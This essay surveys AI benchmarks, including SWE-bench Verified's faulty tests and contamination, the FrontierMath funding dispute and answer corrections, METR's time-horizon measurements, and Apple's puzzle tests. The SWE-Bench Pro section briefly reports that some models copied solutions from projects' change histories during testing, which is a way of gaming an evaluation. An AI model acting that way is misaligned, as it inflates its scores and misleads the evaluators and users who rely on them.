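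Later projects made the collections bigger and the tasks longer. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) started from 6 million pull requests and turned suitable ones into tasks in almost the same format as SWE-bench. *SWE-MILE* (2026) mentions another collection in which a model must write an entire repository from a description. SWE-bench's format had become a standard for training data, a more direct influence on research than ARC-AGI had at a similar age. Training on these tasks also seems to teach models more than the format. *daVinci-Env* (2026) reports that a model trained this way scored 66.0% on SWE-bench Verified and gained up to 12 points in mathematical reasoning and 5 points on science benchmarks.

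### Why OpenAI abandoned Verified

By early 2026 the top score on SWE-bench Verified was 80.9%, up only six points in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gave two reasons for no longer reporting scores on the benchmark.

Many of the remaining tasks were faulty despite the earlier screening. OpenAI picked 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers review each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4%. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One test imports a function named get_annotation, a name that doesn't appear in the issue, so a correct fix fails if it uses a different name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't requested in the issue.

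The 59.4% figure applies only to tasks that OpenAI selected because a good model kept failing them, where flaws should be most common. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of Verified, though people sometimes quote the percentage as if it applied to the whole benchmark.

The other reason was contamination, since the repositories and their fixes are public. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each task, and all three reproduced material from some of the fixes. Given only the ID of a task from the web framework Django, Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix, including its line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from another fix word for word. OpenAI's own GPT-5.2 reproduced an entire fix from a short hint, and had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of those tasks, it mentioned a parameter that Django introduced in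 a later version. The hidden tests required that parameter, but the issue did not.

OpenAI published examples of contamination but no rate, so nobody can subtract its effect from the scores. OpenAI's competitors also had more to lose, since Anthropic's models had led on Verified for most of its history (METR, 2026). But OpenAI's own model is among the examples, and later scores strengthen the argument. R&D World (2026) lists 95.0% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. A model with that score fails only 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 or so that OpenAI considered flawed. A very capable model might guess some of the hidden requirements from the surrounding code, but it seems very unlikely that it guessed them all.

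### Whether maintainers would accept the fixes

Jimenez and colleagues had warned in 2023 that passing tests was not enough, because model-written code was often less thorough, efficient or readable than human code. To check how much this matters, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench repositories to review 296 AI-written fixes as they would any pull request, without telling them who or what had written each one.

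Maintainers don't always agree, so METR also gave them some of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted 68% of these, and METR treated that as the maximum, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were on average 24 points below the automatic ones, and maintainers would not have merged about half of the fixes that passed the tests.

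Some rejections were about style. In others, the fix did not resolve the issue or broke other code, which the tests should have caught. Unlike human contributors, the models could not respond to comments, and METR thinks better instructions could remove many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The result therefore does not establish a limit on what AI can do, but it shows that a score of 60% does not mean a model solves 60% of real issues.

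METR's findings appear to conflict with OpenAI's. METR's maintainers reviewed a small sample of fixes that had failed the tests and found a valid fix for only 1 of 27 issues, whereas OpenAI blamed the tests for most of the hard cases. Both can be right, because a fix that fails an unfair test can still be wrong. Strict tests lower the score, while lax tests and memorised answers raise it. For the models that METR studied, the scores were clearly too high overall.

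### The replacements

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the company Scale AI with 731 public tasks. When it came out, most top models scored above 70% on Verified, but Scale Labs reported that the best of them on Pro, GPT-5, scored only 23.3%. Eight months later the top score was 80.3%. OpenAI then audited Pro too, estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tasks had tests so thin that incomplete fixes could pass. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. To prevent such copying, Cognition had deleted these records before testing Devin in 2024.

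Some newer benchmarks also grade code quality. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gives each model two scores, one for passing tests and one that also takes quality into account. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on tests alone (56.8% to 46.5%) but lower with quality included (15.9% to 29.1%). Snorkel AI (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had raised the best tests-only score to 62.1% by the end of July. Cognition's FrontierCode, which applies the standards of production software, gave Fable 5 a similar 29.3% in June, when the model was scoring about 80% on Pro, according to The Decoder. The gap that METR measured in models from 2024 and 2025 has evidently not closed.

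DeepSWE avoids the most direct form of contamination. People wrote its problems and tests for the benchmark instead of taking them from finished work, so models could not have memorised the fixes. Its solutions also have about 5.5 times as many lines of code as Pro's, according to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*. GPT-5.5 still solved 70% of the problems. InfoQ (2026) reports that in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 74.1% on version 1.1 and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work. These scores are the best reason to think that most of the improvement since 2023 is real.

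Small tests by working programmers have had similar results. Kryukov and Petrov (2026) tested models on 21 real tasks from Ruby on Rails, a framework for building websites, with three runs per task. Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 58 of its 63 runs, typically in about five minutes. For someone who defines AGI by the ability to do paid work, that is substantial progress. But employers also need code that colleagues can accept and maintain, and the leading model on Senior SWE-Bench in early July 2026 failed to produce it on 7 tasks out of 10.

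## FrontierMath: who paid for the test and who saw the questions

By late 2024, the best models were scoring over 90% on GSM8K and similar mathematics tests, so the research institute Epoch AI built a far harder test. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced hundreds of unpublished problems, written with help from more than 60 mathematicians. None of the models tested solved more than 2% of them. Six weeks later, OpenAI announced that o3 had solved about 25%. The public then learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark and had most of the questions and answers.

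### Answers that a program can check

Mathematicians usually write their results as proofs, which experts have to check line by line. Epoch wanted automatic marking, so it asked only for problems with definite answers, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula, which a program can compare with the known solution. One sample problem is to find a polynomial of degree 19 with certain properties.

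A much easier question of this kind is how many ways 32 dominoes can cover a chessboard. The answer is 12,988,816, which nobody will guess. But the number doesn't show whether the solver derived a general formula or used the shortcut of writing a small program to count the coverings. Epoch's reviewers looked for such shortcuts and required that a solver have less than a 1% chance of guessing the answer without doing the mathematics.

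Besiroglu and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and let them write and run Python code. They also showed some of the hardest problems to winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Terence Tao thought that, without an expert in the area, solving them in the near term would take something like a graduate student in a related field working with AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers had "no idea how to solve" the ones he saw. Their comments apply only to those problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the benchmark starts at undergraduate level, so a model can score well above 2% without solving anything that would have stumped Gowers.

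When Epoch AI interviewed mathematicians about the future of their field, Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do research unassisted within three to four years. Richard Borcherds, another Fields medallist, guessed that AI would overtake human researchers in about ten years.

### The funding and the apology

OpenAI announced o3's FrontierMath and ARC-AGI results on 20 December 2024. The same day, Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support. The four earlier versions had not mentioned the company.

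In January a contractor who had worked on the benchmark complained about this on the forum LessWrong, in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. The mathematicians had signed confidentiality agreements and avoided emailing about the problems to prevent leaks. Many didn't know that an AI company was paying for the work, and the contractor believed that most expected Epoch to keep the questions to itself.

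Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologised in a reply. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the o3 launch, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally. Besiroglu also said that Epoch could check scores independently using a held-out set that OpenAI had never seen. But Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing that set and had not yet verified the 25% score. Glazer personally thought the score was legitimate.

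Epoch then published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had all the questions and all the solutions except those to 50 problems, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's models but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions with anyone else. The contract had allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, so the contract doesn't fully explain why many of them hadn't known.

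A developer that promises not to train on the problems can still benefit from having them. Commenters on the LessWrong post pointed out that it can test many small experimental models on the problems and keep whichever training methods raise the score. Other companies would learn only how their finished models had done. One commenter suspected that some contributors had joined to help the public notice dangerous capabilities early, and had instead given OpenAI a score to optimise.

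In January 2025, the only evidence for o3's score was OpenAI's own report, and OpenAI had built the model, paid for the test and held the answers. The economist Paul Romer called the episode "the collapse of Frontier Math" in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*. That goes too far, because the problems were still hard and Epoch could still test models on them.

### Two scores for o3

When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%, compared with the 25% OpenAI had claimed, according to *OpenAI's o3 claimed 25%, independent test says "try 10"* (Gülen, 2025). *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* still lists the three possible reasons Epoch suggested for the gap. OpenAI might have used a better harness, it might have given the model more computing power, or the two sets of problems might have differed in difficulty, since OpenAI used an earlier set of 180 and Epoch used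 290. OpenAI might also have tested a different model, or one that had trained on the answers.

The choice of problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means about 45 correct answers. If Epoch's 290 problems included those 180, a system that solved the same 45 and nothing else would still have scored over 15%.

There is better evidence that the 25% came from a stronger model with more computing power. ARC Prize said that every released version of o3 was smaller than the one it tested in December. Gülen also reports that Mark Chen of OpenAI attributed the 25% to "aggressive test-time compute", meaning that the model did a great deal of computing on each problem.

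Test conditions can also greatly affect a single model's score. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini, a smaller model, while Epoch measured only 11% with its own harness.

Training on the answers is a poor explanation for the gap, because a model that had memorised them would probably have done well in Epoch's test too. It would explain the gap only if OpenAI had trained the December version, but not the released one, on the answers. Nobody can rule this out without the December version's score on held-out problems.

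In *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, Epoch later compared a newer OpenAI model's scores on the two groups of problems. On the original problems, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of those whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of those whose solutions Epoch had withheld. On a harder set called Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of those OpenAI didn't have. Neither difference was statistically significant. With only 53 withheld solutions in the first set and 20 in the second, the comparison could easily miss a modest advantage, but it should have revealed wholesale memorisation. It also can't detect any benefit from using the benchmark to choose training methods, because that would raise scores on both groups.

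### Tier 4 and the faulty problems

Scientific American reports that Glazer began work on Tier 4 after finding in April 2025 that o4-mini, another OpenAI model, could solve around 20% of the existing questions. Tier 4 originally had 50 problems, which can take experts weeks to solve. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a best score of 13%, from GPT-5 Pro.

GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. On one problem that no model had solved before, it seems to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known the preprint existed. Using it bypassed the reasoning the author wanted to test, but a mathematician who found it would have used it too.

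In 2024, Epoch AI rechecked a random sample of FrontierMath problems and estimated that about 1 in 20 contained errors. A much larger review in June 2026 found errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338, of which 43 are in Tier 4.

A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so many earlier scores were probably too low. Epoch AI once estimated that the models of the time would solve less than 70% of the original problems, however often they tried. The wrong answers may have caused part of that limit. After the corrections, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the original problems and 88% on Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

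Digital Applied (2026) reports that GPT-5.5's Tier 4 score rose from about 35% to 72.5% with the new version of FrontierMath. Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed 7, so the corrections could explain nearly all of this rise only if GPT-5.5 solved every corrected problem. Different test settings or luck may have contributed.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had scored 98% on Tier 4. The results table gives 97.6%, or 40 of the 41 unpublished problems. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8%. OpenAI's access to the questions can't explain Astra's score, because Epoch had originally withheld 20 Tier 4 problems from OpenAI. Even if all 7 problems that Epoch later removed from the tier were among those 20, 13 would remain. If Astra missed only one problem in total, it solved at least 12 that OpenAI had not seen. OpenAI doesn't say who ran the test, but Epoch must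 have been involved if it still held those problems.

Tier 4 can therefore no longer distinguish the best models from one another. Less than two years earlier, the best models at the time failed at least 98% of the problems in an easier set.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Every problem in the four tiers has an answer that its author already knows. In research, a mathematician may not know whether a conjecture is true or whether existing methods can settle it. Epoch therefore built two more benchmarks from unsolved problems.

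Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, chose them for their importance and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt per problem, with limits of $300 and 72 hours.

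GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 open problems (3%), and four other models solved none. With more attempts and larger budgets, Astra solved five, at a total cost of over $220,000. Almost the same model had nearly completed Tier 4 (Epoch used a pre-release version).

Part of that difference comes from the requirement to use Lean. An OpenAI model had earlier disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The ordinary proof took 18 pages, but the Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to include a proof of a known theorem that Lean's library lacked. A model might therefore find a proof but use up its budget before finishing the Lean version. The 3% is still useful because it takes failures into account, while AI companies announce their successes but rarely disclose how many problems their models attempted.

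Epoch AI also maintains Open Problems, a collection of 50 unsolved problems as of July 2026, each with its own program to check proposed solutions. Even so, it can be hard to decide what counts as a success. In March 2026, AI solved a conjecture that the mathematician Will Brian had published with a colleague in 2019. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Brian had expected a solution to be publishable in a specialist journal. Epoch removed the problem in July after deciding it was not notable enough. Dropping a problem after AI solves it invites the complaint that the standard for success changes once AI meets it, although Epoch also dropped problems whose checking programs were unreliable.

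Credit for solutions is also hard to assign. In August, Epoch credited one solution to humans because they could not separate their own reasoning from the AI's. A month later, it introduced a "human + AI" label for cases where AI was instrumental but did not work alone.

Epoch owns Open Problems and sells anyone access to the programs that check solutions. OpenAI is the only buyer so far, so it may still have an advantage over its competitors. However, Epoch disclosed the arrangement, and there are no known answers to leak.

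### Answers, proofs and understanding

Epoch acknowledged early on that solving FrontierMath problems is not quite the same as constructing original proofs. The mathematician Martin Hairer drew a stronger distinction in The Star's *These mathematicians are putting AI to the test* (2026), saying that language models were good at solving made-up problems but that he had not seen a plausible example of one producing "a genuinely new idea and/or concept".

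AI has since settled several major open questions. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* mentions the unit distance result in May 2026 and a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, found by Claude Fable and announced in July. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

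These results show that AI can do much more than answer questions with known solutions. They don't fully settle Hairer's point, since a model can find a counterexample without inventing a new concept, and Alpöge supplied some of the direction for the Riemann proof. Several mathematicians told Understanding AI that AI would be poor at "theory-building", meaning the creation of new definitions and frameworks. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, was sceptical of that prediction because people had earlier said AI would never do mathematics at all, and then that it would never get beyond competition problems.

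AI is already part of ordinary mathematical work. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial research contribution. These figures are better evidence of how much AI helps working mathematicians than any score on closed questions, though some of the increase may come from authors becoming more willing to acknowledge using AI.

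Mathematicians also want to know why a result is true. In July 2026 Tao warned that a major result might soon have a verified proof that no human could understand or explain. The Riemann proof came four months later as 17 million lines of Lean code, which showed that the hypothesis is true but left mathematicians to work out why. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop", according to Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*.

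## METR's time horizons: one graph and several readings

Scores such as 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier and 1.96% on SWE-bench have no common scale, and the best models saturate most benchmarks within a year or two. METR, whose study of SWE-bench fixes showed how much automatic scores can overstate a model's ability, wanted a measure that would cover both the weak models of 2019 and much stronger later ones. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed human working time as the unit. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. When they plotted horizons against models' release dates, they found that horizons doubled about every seven months.

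### Timing people on the same tasks

The original suite has 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each one. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Fixing a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and writing a script to convert data between two formats takes 56 minutes. One of the longest, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, takes 8 hours.

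METR paid professionals with about five years' experience to attempt the tasks, and collected over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. It defined a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, because one very slow attempt distorts a geometric mean less than an ordinary one. For 21 tasks without human times, METR used its researchers' estimates. Each AI model then attempted each task about eight times.

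Kwa and colleagues fitted this curve to each model's successes and failures:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here p is the model's chance of success, t is the time people need for the task, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the part in brackets is zero and σ(0) is one half, so h is the task length at which the model should succeed half the time. Because of the logarithms, going from 10 minutes to 20 minutes is the same step as going from 10 hours to 20 hours.

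For GPT-5, METR reported a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%, figures that tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, posted on LessWrong when they came out. They are enough to recover the curve. σ(x) reaches 0.8 when x is about 1.39, and the natural logarithm of 137/25 is about 1.70, so β is about 0.82. GPT-5's predicted success is then:

| Time a person needs | GPT-5's chance of success |
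|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

GPT-5's time horizon at 80% success is less than a fifth of its horizon at 50%. Kwa and colleagues found a similar drop across models, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones. At 98% success, GPT-5's curve gives a horizon of about 70 seconds, though METR has far too few tasks to measure reliability that high.

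*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) considers a simple explanation for why the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% one. If an agent has a fixed chance of a fatal mistake for each minute a task would take a person, a model that succeeds half the time at two-hour tasks will succeed a quarter of the time at four-hour ones. That would make the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% one. The real drop is larger, probably because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty for a model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeds on every attempt at about a third of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours and fails on every attempt at about another third.

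People also often misread the horizon as the length of time an AI can work alone. When AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than a person would.

### From seven months to 3.6

GPT-2 (2019) had a horizon of 2 seconds, and o3 (2025) had one of about 110 minutes. The best-fitting doubling time over that period was 207 days (95% confidence interval 166 to 240). The 80% horizons were shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

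Kwa and colleagues extended the trend line to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and got a date between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They chose a month partly because the researcher Richard Ngo had argued that a "1-month AGI", an AI that could beat most knowledgeable people at any task when each had a month, would surpass humans at founding companies and making scientific discoveries. Kwa and colleagues noted that their forecast was narrower, since they had tested only software and research tasks.

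The doubling time depends on the tasks and the years included. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, and the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Although the models themselves had not changed, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of an early GPT-4 fell by 35%. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because the best models failed so few of the suite's tasks.

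METR therefore added longer and harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year, compared with about threefold if it doubles every seven months. At the faster rate, a 27-hour horizon in November 2026 would grow to one month by about September 2027, nearly two years before the original central estimate of mid-2029.

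Forecasting even a year ahead has been hard. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. METR soon put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) wrote in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, that her forecasts already felt much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess. But that figure comes from different tasks, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so neither her forecast nor her retraction has been reliably tested.

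### Forecasts, headlines and a doubling that isn't twice as good

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research. It called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. Forecasting a date from the graph depends heavily on the forecaster's assumptions. An AGI could in principle complete a task of any length, so at some point the horizon should grow faster than exponentially, with each doubling taking less time than the last, but how much less is a guess. In the group's forecasting model, changing this parameter alone can move the arrival of an AI that automates coding from 2028 to 2050, according to an account of the graph's limitations by one of its main authors, published in January (METR, 2026).

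People have also used the graph to argue that progress is slower than some expected. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, whose program search did well on ARC-AGI-1, reviewed his timelines in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5* (2025). He had found the arguments for very fast progress that year reasonably compelling, and such progress might have produced an 8-hour horizon by then. GPT-5's horizon was just over two hours, and he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than usual but not much faster. A commenter on tdo's post thought GPT-5's 25-minute horizon at 80% success was strong evidence against the curve in *AI 2027*, which reached about four hours by the end of 2025.

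The press mostly focused on the doubling. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) described a tech world closely following each update to "one graph" and told readers that AI was getting twice as good roughly every seven months. The graph doesn't support that claim. A model whose horizon doubles can do tasks twice as long, but METR's author warned that this doesn't double the amount of work people can hand over. A model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes longer to fix.

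Equal multiples on the graph don't represent equal gains, even on METR's own tasks. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used the results of 26 AI systems to estimate how hard each task is for AI, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models moved through this easier range between GPT-4 in 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the apparent speed-up in those years but can't explain the growth since then, which happened above 30 minutes.

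### Few long tasks and few human times

Even the enlarged suite of January 2026 had only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had human times for just 5 of them. With so few long tasks, the estimates are very uncertain. METR first gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours, and the January account left open whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Analytical choices matter more as the suite saturates. METR (2026) found in March that correcting one modelling mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

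The human times are also uncertain, because few people attempted each task and nearly half of the attempts at the longer ones failed. METR ignores failed attempts because, it says, people often failed for irrelevant reasons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a LessWrong contributor who writes as ErnestScribbler reran the analysis and found that counting failed attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, so ignoring them makes the models look worse than they are. If the human times were all too high or all too low by as much as one person's time usually differs from another's, the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

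METR replies that the trend matters more than any model's exact horizon. If every human completion time is too long by the same factor, so is every horizon, and the doubling time stays the same. ErnestScribbler's results support this, since the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The reply is weaker if the errors grow with task length. If METR's guesses are accurate for one-hour tasks but double the true length for 20-hour tasks, recent models would appear to have gained an extra doubling. Tom Cunningham of METR raised this as a possible explanation for the acceleration in 2025. ErnestScribbler could not test a related possibility, that METR gave the hardest tasks to its strongest people. There is good evidence that horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, but somewhat weaker evidence for how much that growth has accelerated.

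### Tidy tasks and untidy work

Critics also object that the graph mostly concerns software. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied a looser version of the method to other benchmarks, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, which were about as long in mathematics as in software but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. The January account puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in a real kitchen at about two minutes. METR therefore defends the doubling trend but concedes that the length of the horizon varies by domain. For anyone who defines AGI as matching people across a broad range of tasks, the short horizons matter at least as much as the long ones.

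Within software, METR chose tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and most jobs have neither. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the situation changes while the agent is working. Models did worse on messier tasks than on less messy ones of the same length, but improved at about the same rate on both. The similar rates offer some reassurance about the trend, though even the messier tasks had automatic scoring and didn't involve working with colleagues. METR's author admits that it is hard to build such a test without overestimating performance in real work, because AI companies train their models on verifiable tasks like these.

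In November 2026 METR added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was unsurprised by the results.

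The day after that update, Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared extrapolations of the graph with data on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios probably exaggerate the gap. Naam estimated the horizons from another index of model ability instead of using METR's measurements. An 80% threshold is also very sensitive to impossible tasks, an objection he discusses. If a fifth of the jobs researchers give to agents are impossible, even a perfect agent will barely reach 80%.

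The gap is smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), one of Naam's sources, estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That suggests a horizon of roughly three hours, about a ninth of METR's 27 hours. Naam is right that a horizon on tidy tasks greatly overstates how much ordinary research an agent can do alone, even if the factor is closer to ten than forty.

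### Developers who were slower with AI

METR had found a similar mismatch in 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* reports an experiment in which 16 developers did 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI allowed or forbidden at random for each task. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster.

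At the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour, which makes the slowdown look strange. Another METR experiment helps explain it. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix faults in METR's own code as the people who maintained it, and that models' success rates fitted the contractors' times. An hour of a contractor's work may therefore be 3 to 12 minutes of a maintainer's. Someone who can fix a fault in 10 minutes can easily spend that long writing instructions for an AI and checking its work.

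The trial provides little evidence about the models of late 2026, and repeating it has become difficult. METR (2026) decided in February to change the design, partly because of how developers selected tasks and partly because they had begun running several agents at once. If developers leave out the tasks they least want to do without AI, a trial will underestimate AI's benefit. And when someone supervises three agents, it isn't clear how much of their time to count towards each task.

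In a newer METR pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), all participants had eight hours to speed up the same model-training script, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, which means they worked about 1.8 times as fast. This is evidence that better models save researchers time, at least on a task with a clear measure of success. Because no group worked without AI, the pilot can't show how much time either model saves compared with working unaided.

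METR also examined research inside Anthropic. It estimated that AI progress there was about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded within days by shortening their timelines in the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They all now expect that in 2027 a company would do better with AIs alone doing its research than with the best human team working without AI. In August, the most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

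Their new forecast relies on an estimate that outsiders can hardly check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. By contrast, METR publishes its time horizon data and analysis code, so Nguyen, Fithian and ErnestScribbler could test the graph themselves.

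## Apple's puzzle tests: a reported failure of reasoning and the replies to it

In June 2025, researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on increasingly large versions of four simple puzzles, rather than collecting different, longer tasks as METR did. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) reported that the models solved the small versions but almost none of the large ones, and that they wrote less reasoning once the puzzles became too hard for them. Some readers took this as proof that language models do not reason. Others blamed the test, parts of which were flawed.

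### Puzzles that grow

Shojaee and colleagues suspected contamination in mathematics benchmarks. Models did worse on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 edition, even though human contestants did better in 2025. Researchers can make a puzzle harder without changing its rules, and a program can check every move.

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of discs on the first, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the stack to the third peg one disc at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. With three discs, the solver moves the top two to the middle peg (three moves), the largest to the third peg (one move), and the other two on top of it (three more). Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N discs need 2^N − 1 moves. Ten discs need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767, though the method stays the same.

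In checker jumping, red and blue pieces swap sides along a row with one empty space. In river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

The tests mainly compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, with their counterparts that answer without reasoning at length. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size and up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A single illegal move made an attempt a failure.

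On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but the accuracy of both kinds fell to about zero on the largest. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude almost always solved puzzles with five discs, while DeepSeek-R1 solved eight discs in 18.2% of attempts and nine almost never. The reasoning models also failed puzzles with much shorter solutions, including river crossings with three pairs, which take only 11 trips. Their reasoning got longer as the puzzles grew, then shorter around the size where accuracy collapsed, even though they had plenty of tokens left.

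### Knockout blow or trick question

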